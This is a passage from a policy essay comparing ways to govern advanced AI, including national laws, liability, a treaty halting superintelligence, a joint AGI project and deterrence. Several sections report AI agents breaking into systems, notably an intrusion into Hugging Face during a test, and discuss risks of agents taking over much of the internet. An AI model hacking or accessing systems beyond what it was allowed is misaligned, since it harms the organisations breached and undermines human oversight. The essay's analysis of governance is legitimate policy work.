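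One might expect large companies to lobby for rules that mainly helped them, but the evidence is mixed. Baker and colleagues describe lobbying against regulation, while Amodei, who previously asked mainly for disclosure, now wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. His warnings may be sincere even if such rules would also burden his smaller rivals. Whether concern or self-interest is the stronger motive, a government can exempt small models that pass a cheap initial check, pay for the evaluations from a levy on large developers, and keep companies from choosing their own evaluators.

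A global authority could also help governments silence their critics, because governments disagree about what counts as manipulation. Wong and Fedasiuk regard China's diplomacy on AI governance as a threat to American leadership (*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, 2026). But if the worry is Chinese influence over the rules, staying out of the negotiations is unlikely to reduce it.

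Verification could also be dangerous. Some proposals include monitoring where AI researchers work, or building a switch into chips that could turn them off remotely. A government that controlled the switch could shut down a rival's hospitals as easily as its training runs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power. They suggest limiting verification to very large uses of chips, protecting the data that inspectors collect, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The same caution is a reason to leave political speech out of an agreement altogether, though the agreement would then do less about influence.

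These dangers have to be compared with the power companies already have. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. That is over 750 million people with no say in how those companies train their models. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, called for a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power" (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*).

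Some of that power is easier to escape than a government's, because people can switch to another assistant. They couldn't easily leave a global regulator, which is a good reason to give an international body the power to inspect and publish its findings, and to leave bans to national governments whose courts can overturn them. Publication alone would not stop a determined developer, but it would give the governments of those 750 million people evidence to act on.

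### The cost of waiting

A safeguard that delays a model's release also delays the model's benefits. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 20,000 more lives a year than existing models do, and testing delays it by three months. Doctors would then save 5,000 fewer lives. If the danger is a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, testing must lower the chance of that pandemic by more than 0.05 percentage points to save more lives, on average, than are lost to the delay.

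That is a small reduction, but some tests might not achieve it. Most new models offer neither so large a benefit nor so large a danger, and nobody can measure the change in probability accurately. The calculation mainly shows that the same delay can be sensible for one model and wasteful for another. Some safeguards hardly delay anything. A company can report an incident after release, and telling users that an adviser has a sponsor takes one line on the screen.

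### Access for poorer countries

At the Security Council debate in 2025, Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa had 18% of the world's population but only 1% of its capacity for storing and processing data. Rules could widen this gap. Under the chip-tracking scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would presume against any transfer of chips to places outside the system. A country that couldn't afford to build monitored data centres might then have to rent computing power from abroad, and some proposals would restrict such rentals for countries outside the agreement.

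But poorer countries also have reasons to want safeguards. Ryan notes that many have weak cyber defences and health systems that couldn't cope with a surge of patients. Attaf said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for testing the technology. An agreement could offer access in return for compliance, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with peaceful nuclear technology. It could also relax existing restrictions. The United States limits exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, and Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use the chips could replace some of these broad bans.

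### How an agreement should end

Rules can outlast the danger that justified them. A computing limit that was prudent in 2027 might be pointless by 2035 if researchers had found a reliable way to control powerful models. Finke's paper, published in July 2026, considers how states could end an agreement that capped the computing power used to train a model. It examines older treaties and finds that none specifies a test for whether its purpose has been achieved. They mostly deal with what happens when one country wants to leave early.

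| Treaty | Must a departing state give a reason? | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | No | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Yes, "extraordinary events" | North Korea, though others dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Yes, "extraordinary events" | The United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Yes, "extraordinary events" | Nobody |
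| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | No | The United States, twice |

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the cap by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have worked before. He ranks accuracy first, but more accurate conditions are often harder to verify. Everyone can agree that five years have passed, but that isn't evidence that AI is safer. Progress in controlling AI is far more relevant, though experts may disagree about whether it is enough. A year without incidents is easy to observe, but it is weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

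Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. A state could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, members would be free to respond before it could finish building a data centre to use them.

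This plan protects states against a permanent cap, but it gives an advantage to any government that wants the cap to end. Such a government could reject every proposed condition for five years, then refuse the extension, and the cap would end. If the agreement instead continued until everyone agreed to end it, a government that wanted to hold back its rivals could keep the cap in place by rejecting every proposal to end it. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories decide, which would help, though the states would then argue about who belonged to the group.

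Most safeguards on deployed systems need simpler rules for when they end than a cap on training does. A duty to report incidents requires little work when there are no incidents, and a duty to disclose sponsors would still be useful if AI stopped improving. Tests need regular review because they can become obsolete, so the agreement could require states to renew or replace each test every two years.

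Developers' stated aim of building AGI would be a particularly poor basis for deciding when the agreement ends. If it lapsed when developers renounced the aim, they could end it just by announcing that they had. If it lapsed when they achieved the aim, the parties would need a test for AGI, and Microsoft and OpenAI stopped relying on such a test even in their own contract.

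## Alternatives to a global agreement on deployed systems

An agreement that is hard to enforce and lacks the United States could still be the best option available. Premise 5 can't settle that, because it weighs safeguards only against their drawbacks and not against what else governments could do. Some people prefer national laws, companies' promises, lawsuits or stronger defences. Others want states to agree on limits to AI development, or want to change who builds AGI.

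### National and regional laws

Supporters of national laws reject the claim in premise 4 that no state can contain the risks alone. Courts, inspectors and fines can enforce a national law from the start. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

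American states have weaker penalties. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California and New York both cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Some state laws deal directly with influence. Illinois has banned companies from offering AI as a therapist since August 2025. Licensed therapists there may use AI for paperwork but can't let it make decisions about treatment. New York requires the makers of AI companions to look for signs that users are considering suicide and to remind them during long conversations that they aren't talking to a human. That law would cover the companion app with 100 million users, which falls outside most of the frontier thresholds.

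National laws could also become much stricter. Belfield describes how a requirement to notify the government of a large training run could grow into a requirement to get its permission, which companies already need for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. If a developer refused to comply, the government could stop it from accumulating advanced chips.

A US federal law might weaken state AI laws. In 2025, some members of Congress tried to block such laws without replacing them. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports Amodei's view that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. thezvi also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a different one as its real policy. If he is right, a company can comply with a disclosure law while revealing little about how it makes decisions.

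Legislatures are also slow, as Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but negotiating a treaty and then passing laws to carry it out would usually take even longer. The more serious problem is that national laws have limited reach abroad. A French law can't stop someone in another country from using a model to make a pathogen that reaches France.

### Promises by companies

Companies can act faster than legislatures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each company would decide what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. People who think such promises are enough either reject the claim in premise 4 that firms can't contain the risks, or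 doubt that compulsory safeguards would do more good than harm.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how one company's good practice might spread. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible where researchers are scarce and care about safety. thezvi replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, and so encourages its rivals to race too.

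Anthropic's promise to pause shows how competition can work against safety. The company had pledged to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it removed the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Like the state that adopted safeguards alone in the two-state example, a company that pauses alone is at a disadvantage while its rival carries on. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but the company itself would decide when that had happened.

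The most prominent recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella attended without signing, and that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

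The accord has four layers. A company controls and monitors its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The controls apply during training as well as deployment. They are meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord therefore covers cases that a rule on deployed systems would miss, such as OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

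However, the auditor only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company could adopt a weak control, run it as planned and pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single method of testing, though the companies will meet to develop standards. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so a company could keep every promise in it even if its assistant misled people about pensions.

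### Lawsuits and insurance

Under a liability rule, a government doesn't have to decide in advance which safeguards a company needs. The company pays for the harm it causes, so it has a reason to look for the cheapest way to avoid it. People who would rely on liability alone reject premise 5 because they expect this incentive to work better than a list of required tests.

Liability law is suited to injuries to identifiable people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A new European directive will make such cases easier to bring over products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, including recognised psychological harm, but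 not purely financial loss, so Nadia couldn't use it to recover her pension. A misled voter would have no loss to claim for under any ordinary liability rule.

Liability works badly for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it has, and nobody could sue after an accident that killed everyone. Suppose a developer has $100 billion and runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

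In 2024, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed as a partial remedy that courts add punitive damages for the larger risk when a system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe happened, while it still had the money. The proposal depends on small accidents coming before large ones, and on courts being able to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen.

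A government could also make developers buy insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers' precautions and charge careless developers more. But insurers normally set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. Their funds are also limited, so they might not be able to cover one. The United States requires nuclear power companies to carry insurance but caps what they must pay after an accident, which leaves the public to bear any losses above the cap.

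According to the passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability but doesn't think liability alone would be enough. That seems right. Liability gives companies a reason to take precautions that a regulator never thought of, but only if the harm is small enough for them to pay for and a victim can prove who caused it.

### Defences outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make society better able to withstand harm from AI. They expect even very capable AI to change the world over decades, because organisations take a long time to learn to use a new technology and to trust it with important tasks. They also reject the idea that superintelligence would suddenly escape people's control.

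"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safeguards built into a model are a poor defence against misuse because the model lacks context. If someone asks for a friendly email that persuades people to click a link, the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords. An email filter, a browser or a bank has a better chance of spotting the theft. Similar defences against a pandemic would include disease monitoring and checks by companies that make DNA to order.

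Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject premise 5, at least for safeguards that restrict access to powerful models. They think these restrictions are hard to enforce, and that concentrating AI in a few companies makes society more fragile because one failure could then affect everyone. If many defenders can study and use capable models, they can also find weaknesses before attackers do.

The best reply is that some attacks are much cheaper than the defences against them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives biological weapons as a possible example. It adds that, even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have models that can break into critical systems before anyone has strengthened them.

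The incidents of 2026 support both positions, since Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself but some of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed anything. Better defences would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so people can support building them without accepting all of *AI as Normal Technology*. The case for relying on defences alone does depend on accepting all of it, and on defenders having time to adapt, which they might not have if AI progress keeps accelerating.

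### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. They accept premise 4 in its strongest form because they think one superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everybody. They reject premise 5 because rules on products would come too late. Their draft treaty would let existing AI systems keep running but would prohibit developers from building more capable ones.

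The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. They would be the first members of an executive council that could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body under the council would inspect facilities and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency, the body's director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

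The limits on training depend on the number of operations.

| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval by American and Chinese inspectors at the site, using only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10^23 |

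The ban would begin at a tenth of the computing power at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, was trained with three times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous model, and because later models do more with the same amount.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a declared facility. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so using one to break the ban would be impractical. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and countries outside the treaty would generally be unable to buy them. If inspectors couldn't tell what certain chips were doing, the owner would have to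 turn them off.

The treaty would also ban research into better ways of training general AI models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take only 10^22 in just over four years. Developers could then train it without telling anyone. A single discovery could also shorten that time. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years of progress at once.

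Inspectors would enforce the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so this might be feasible. Countries would respond to serious violations with sanctions at first, and might eventually disrupt a rival's project by other means.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge major drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI abilities, perhaps for decades. The United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think leaving superintelligence to a handful of company leaders would create a greater danger of tyranny.

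Whether a long halt to AI progress is justified depends on how much it would lower the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each year of progress would let doctors save 20,000 more lives annually than the year before. A twenty-year halt would then lead to 20,000 preventable deaths in the first year, 40,000 in the second and about 4.2 million altogether. With eight billion people alive, the halt would still save more lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.05 percentage points. Medicine would remain twenty years behind after the halt ended, so the true death toll and this threshold would both be higher, perhaps several times as high. Anyone who thinks the risk is 10% and the treaty would work should still readily support the halt, but someone who puts the risk near zero or expects the work to continue in secret should not.

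The draft has also become dated. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. METR's estimate that AI had helped make Anthropic's progress nearly twice as fast suggests that this point may be close. If it is, letting existing systems run would be a much larger concession than it was in 2025.

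Scher and colleagues mention developers' stated aim as one reason to expect superintelligence, but their draft wouldn't require inspectors to find out what a developer intended. Parties would assume that any unauthorised work above the limits was aimed at creating superintelligence. Whether a company had broken the rule would therefore depend on what it did, regardless of what it had said about its aims.

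### Calls for prohibition and for a slower pace

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. The statement cites many leading AI companies' stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade. Scher and colleagues count tens of thousands of signatories.

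None of the government instruments in the previous comparison used developers' stated aim of building AGI as a justification. This justification fits the signatories' statement better, because they want to prohibit what the companies say they are building. They have to show that somebody is trying to build it to explain why a ban is needed. The statement would still need something like the limits in the draft treaty before anyone could enforce it, and those limits would also apply to a company that had stated no such aim.

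Some people inside the industry want to slow development without stopping it. Employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and Amodei took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

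He proposed three steps.

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the continuing access that an employee would have, as some bank supervisors have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors could be illegal.
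3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because models were then too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In his November essay he added principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

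The evaluators could be valuable even if nothing else happened. They could tell outsiders how careful a company was without revealing how far it had got. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about companies' progress made the race more dangerous. But thezvi reports that the companies are not providing the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

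The later steps depend on governments that have shown little interest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* denounced Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei invited some of that suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he wants to keep advanced chips from China and prevent it from overtaking the United States. Chinese leaders may wonder why they should help their rival slow down safely while it tries to keep them behind.

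### A shared project to build AGI

States could take over AGI development instead of restraining the companies that are trying to build it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project modelled on Intelsat, an organisation through which countries jointly owned communications satellites. The note is work in progress and its author is sure that many details are wrong, but it is specific enough to show what such a project would involve.

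The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would ban frontier training anywhere else. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access and a share of the profits. Those that kept training would lose AI-related trade.

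The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions by itself. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If all the equity carried votes, the United States and its eight partners would have 67%, just over the two-thirds of votes required. To stop the United States from seizing the project, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model and have access to switches that could shut down its data centres.

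A monopoly project could slow down at dangerous moments because it would have no close rival. But it would also train models with perhaps three or ten times as much computing power as companies would have used, so AGI might arrive sooner. If the monopoly went wrong, no competitor could offer an alternative. The draft treaty also relies on an expert committee to decide when AGI exists, a method that Microsoft and OpenAI adopted in 2025 and soon abandoned.

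Advocates of such a project accept that the risks cross borders but reject premise 5, because they think rules on products wouldn't stop a dangerous race. They want a group of governments to adopt the aim of building AGI, which they don't treat as an offence.

### Selling shares to the world

As another way to share control, Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that AGI companies sell shares widely, including to foreign governments and their citizens, while following the safety rules of the country where they are based. The host government would promise not to seize the companies. Rivals who owned part of a company would have less reason to sabotage it or race against it, because they would profit from its success.

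Bostrom mainly argues that property law already exists and works fairly well, while a new international body might take decades to set up. He doesn't oppose international safety rules and thinks they could develop around the companies. He therefore rejects the idea that a global agreement must come first, but he doesn't reject premise 4. Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026 brought the world a little closer to his model.

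He also claims that the model would be fairer than a project owned by the United States alone, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Ownership of the American project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal share. Ownership of shares worldwide probably scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which is only slightly less unequal. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would each have very little influence.

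Owning shares might not bring much control. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If 1% of shares were founders' shares and the rest were ordinary, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. The numbers are only illustrative, and Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread, but the companies would decide how to divide them.

Shareholders want profits. A pension fund in Lagos that owned part of an AI company would gain if the company skipped an expensive test and nothing went wrong. International ownership may reduce hostility between states, but it relies almost entirely on the host country's laws to protect against misuse and loss of control.

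### Deterrence

One alternative is deterrence, which needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could eventually bomb data centres. Each state would hold back from seeking such power because it expected the others to sabotage its attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the great powers' situation. They also propose strict controls to keep chips and models from terrorists.

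Proponents of deterrence accept that no state can safely ignore the danger of AGI, but doubt that rivals will trust each other enough for an agreement to contain it. They propose that states instead threaten to attack data centres, which could restrain a government that would never sign a treaty. The threat does little about ordinary misuse and nothing about manipulation, because no state would attack a data centre to stop an assistant from flattering its users.

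Its main weakness is that a state has to judge when a rival is getting too close. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but they could not detect a better training method that might put an AI project ahead. A state might also attack because it mistook an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. If the chance of that mistake were 2% a year, the chance of making it at least once in twenty years would be about 33%.

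A developer's stated aim could be dangerous here. Chinese officials could see OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 as a deadline for them to act. Even so, a sensible government would want evidence about data centres and models before attacking.

### Combining the options

The table gives a judgment of how well each option would deal with four risks if it worked roughly as its supporters hope. The last row shows an agreement on deployed systems for comparison.

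| Option | Manipulation | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National and regional law | Yes, for products sold there | Partly, but not from abroad | Partly, where developers are based | Partly |
| Companies' promises | Little | While they keep them | While they keep them | No |
| Liability and insurance | If a victim can prove a covered injury | Partly | Little | No |
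| Resilience | Partly | Yes, where defence can keep up | Little, if AI advances quickly | Partly, by spreading access |
| Halt to superintelligence | No | Partly, by preventing more capable models | Yes, if inspectors can enforce it | Limits companies, but empowers the US and China |
| Amodei's three steps | Little | Partly | Partly, by gaining time | Little |
| Joint AGI project | Little | Partly, by guarding the models | Partly, by reducing races | Limits one state, but creates a monopoly |
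| Open global investment | No | Only through the host's laws | Only through the host's laws | Partly, if votes are widely spread |
| Deterrence | No | Little | Partly, for large projects that rivals can see | Limits one state |
| Agreement on deployed systems | Partly | Yes, except with altered open-weight models | Only if it also covers development | Little |

National laws, liability and resilience are compatible with one another and with a global agreement, and they can strengthen one another. If states agreed on a test of whether AI systems help people make biological weapons, a court could treat a company's failure to run the test as evidence of negligence, and hospitals could prepare for any risks it revealed. Embedded evaluators could supply the reports that the White House accord requires from an outside auditor.

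The larger schemes are harder to combine. A halt would ban the huge training runs that a joint project is meant to carry out. The project could follow the halt, however, since Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending the halt might be a development project under global monitoring. Open investment would create millions of shareholders who stood to lose money from a halt, and some of them would vote against the politicians who proposed one.

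Deterrence could both benefit from a treaty and undermine it. Moving chips into declared facilities would make them easier to inspect and also easier to destroy, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage. But a government that feared an attack would have a strong reason to hide some of its chips.

None of the schemes for controlling AGI development would help Nadia much, so governments would still need rules on products.
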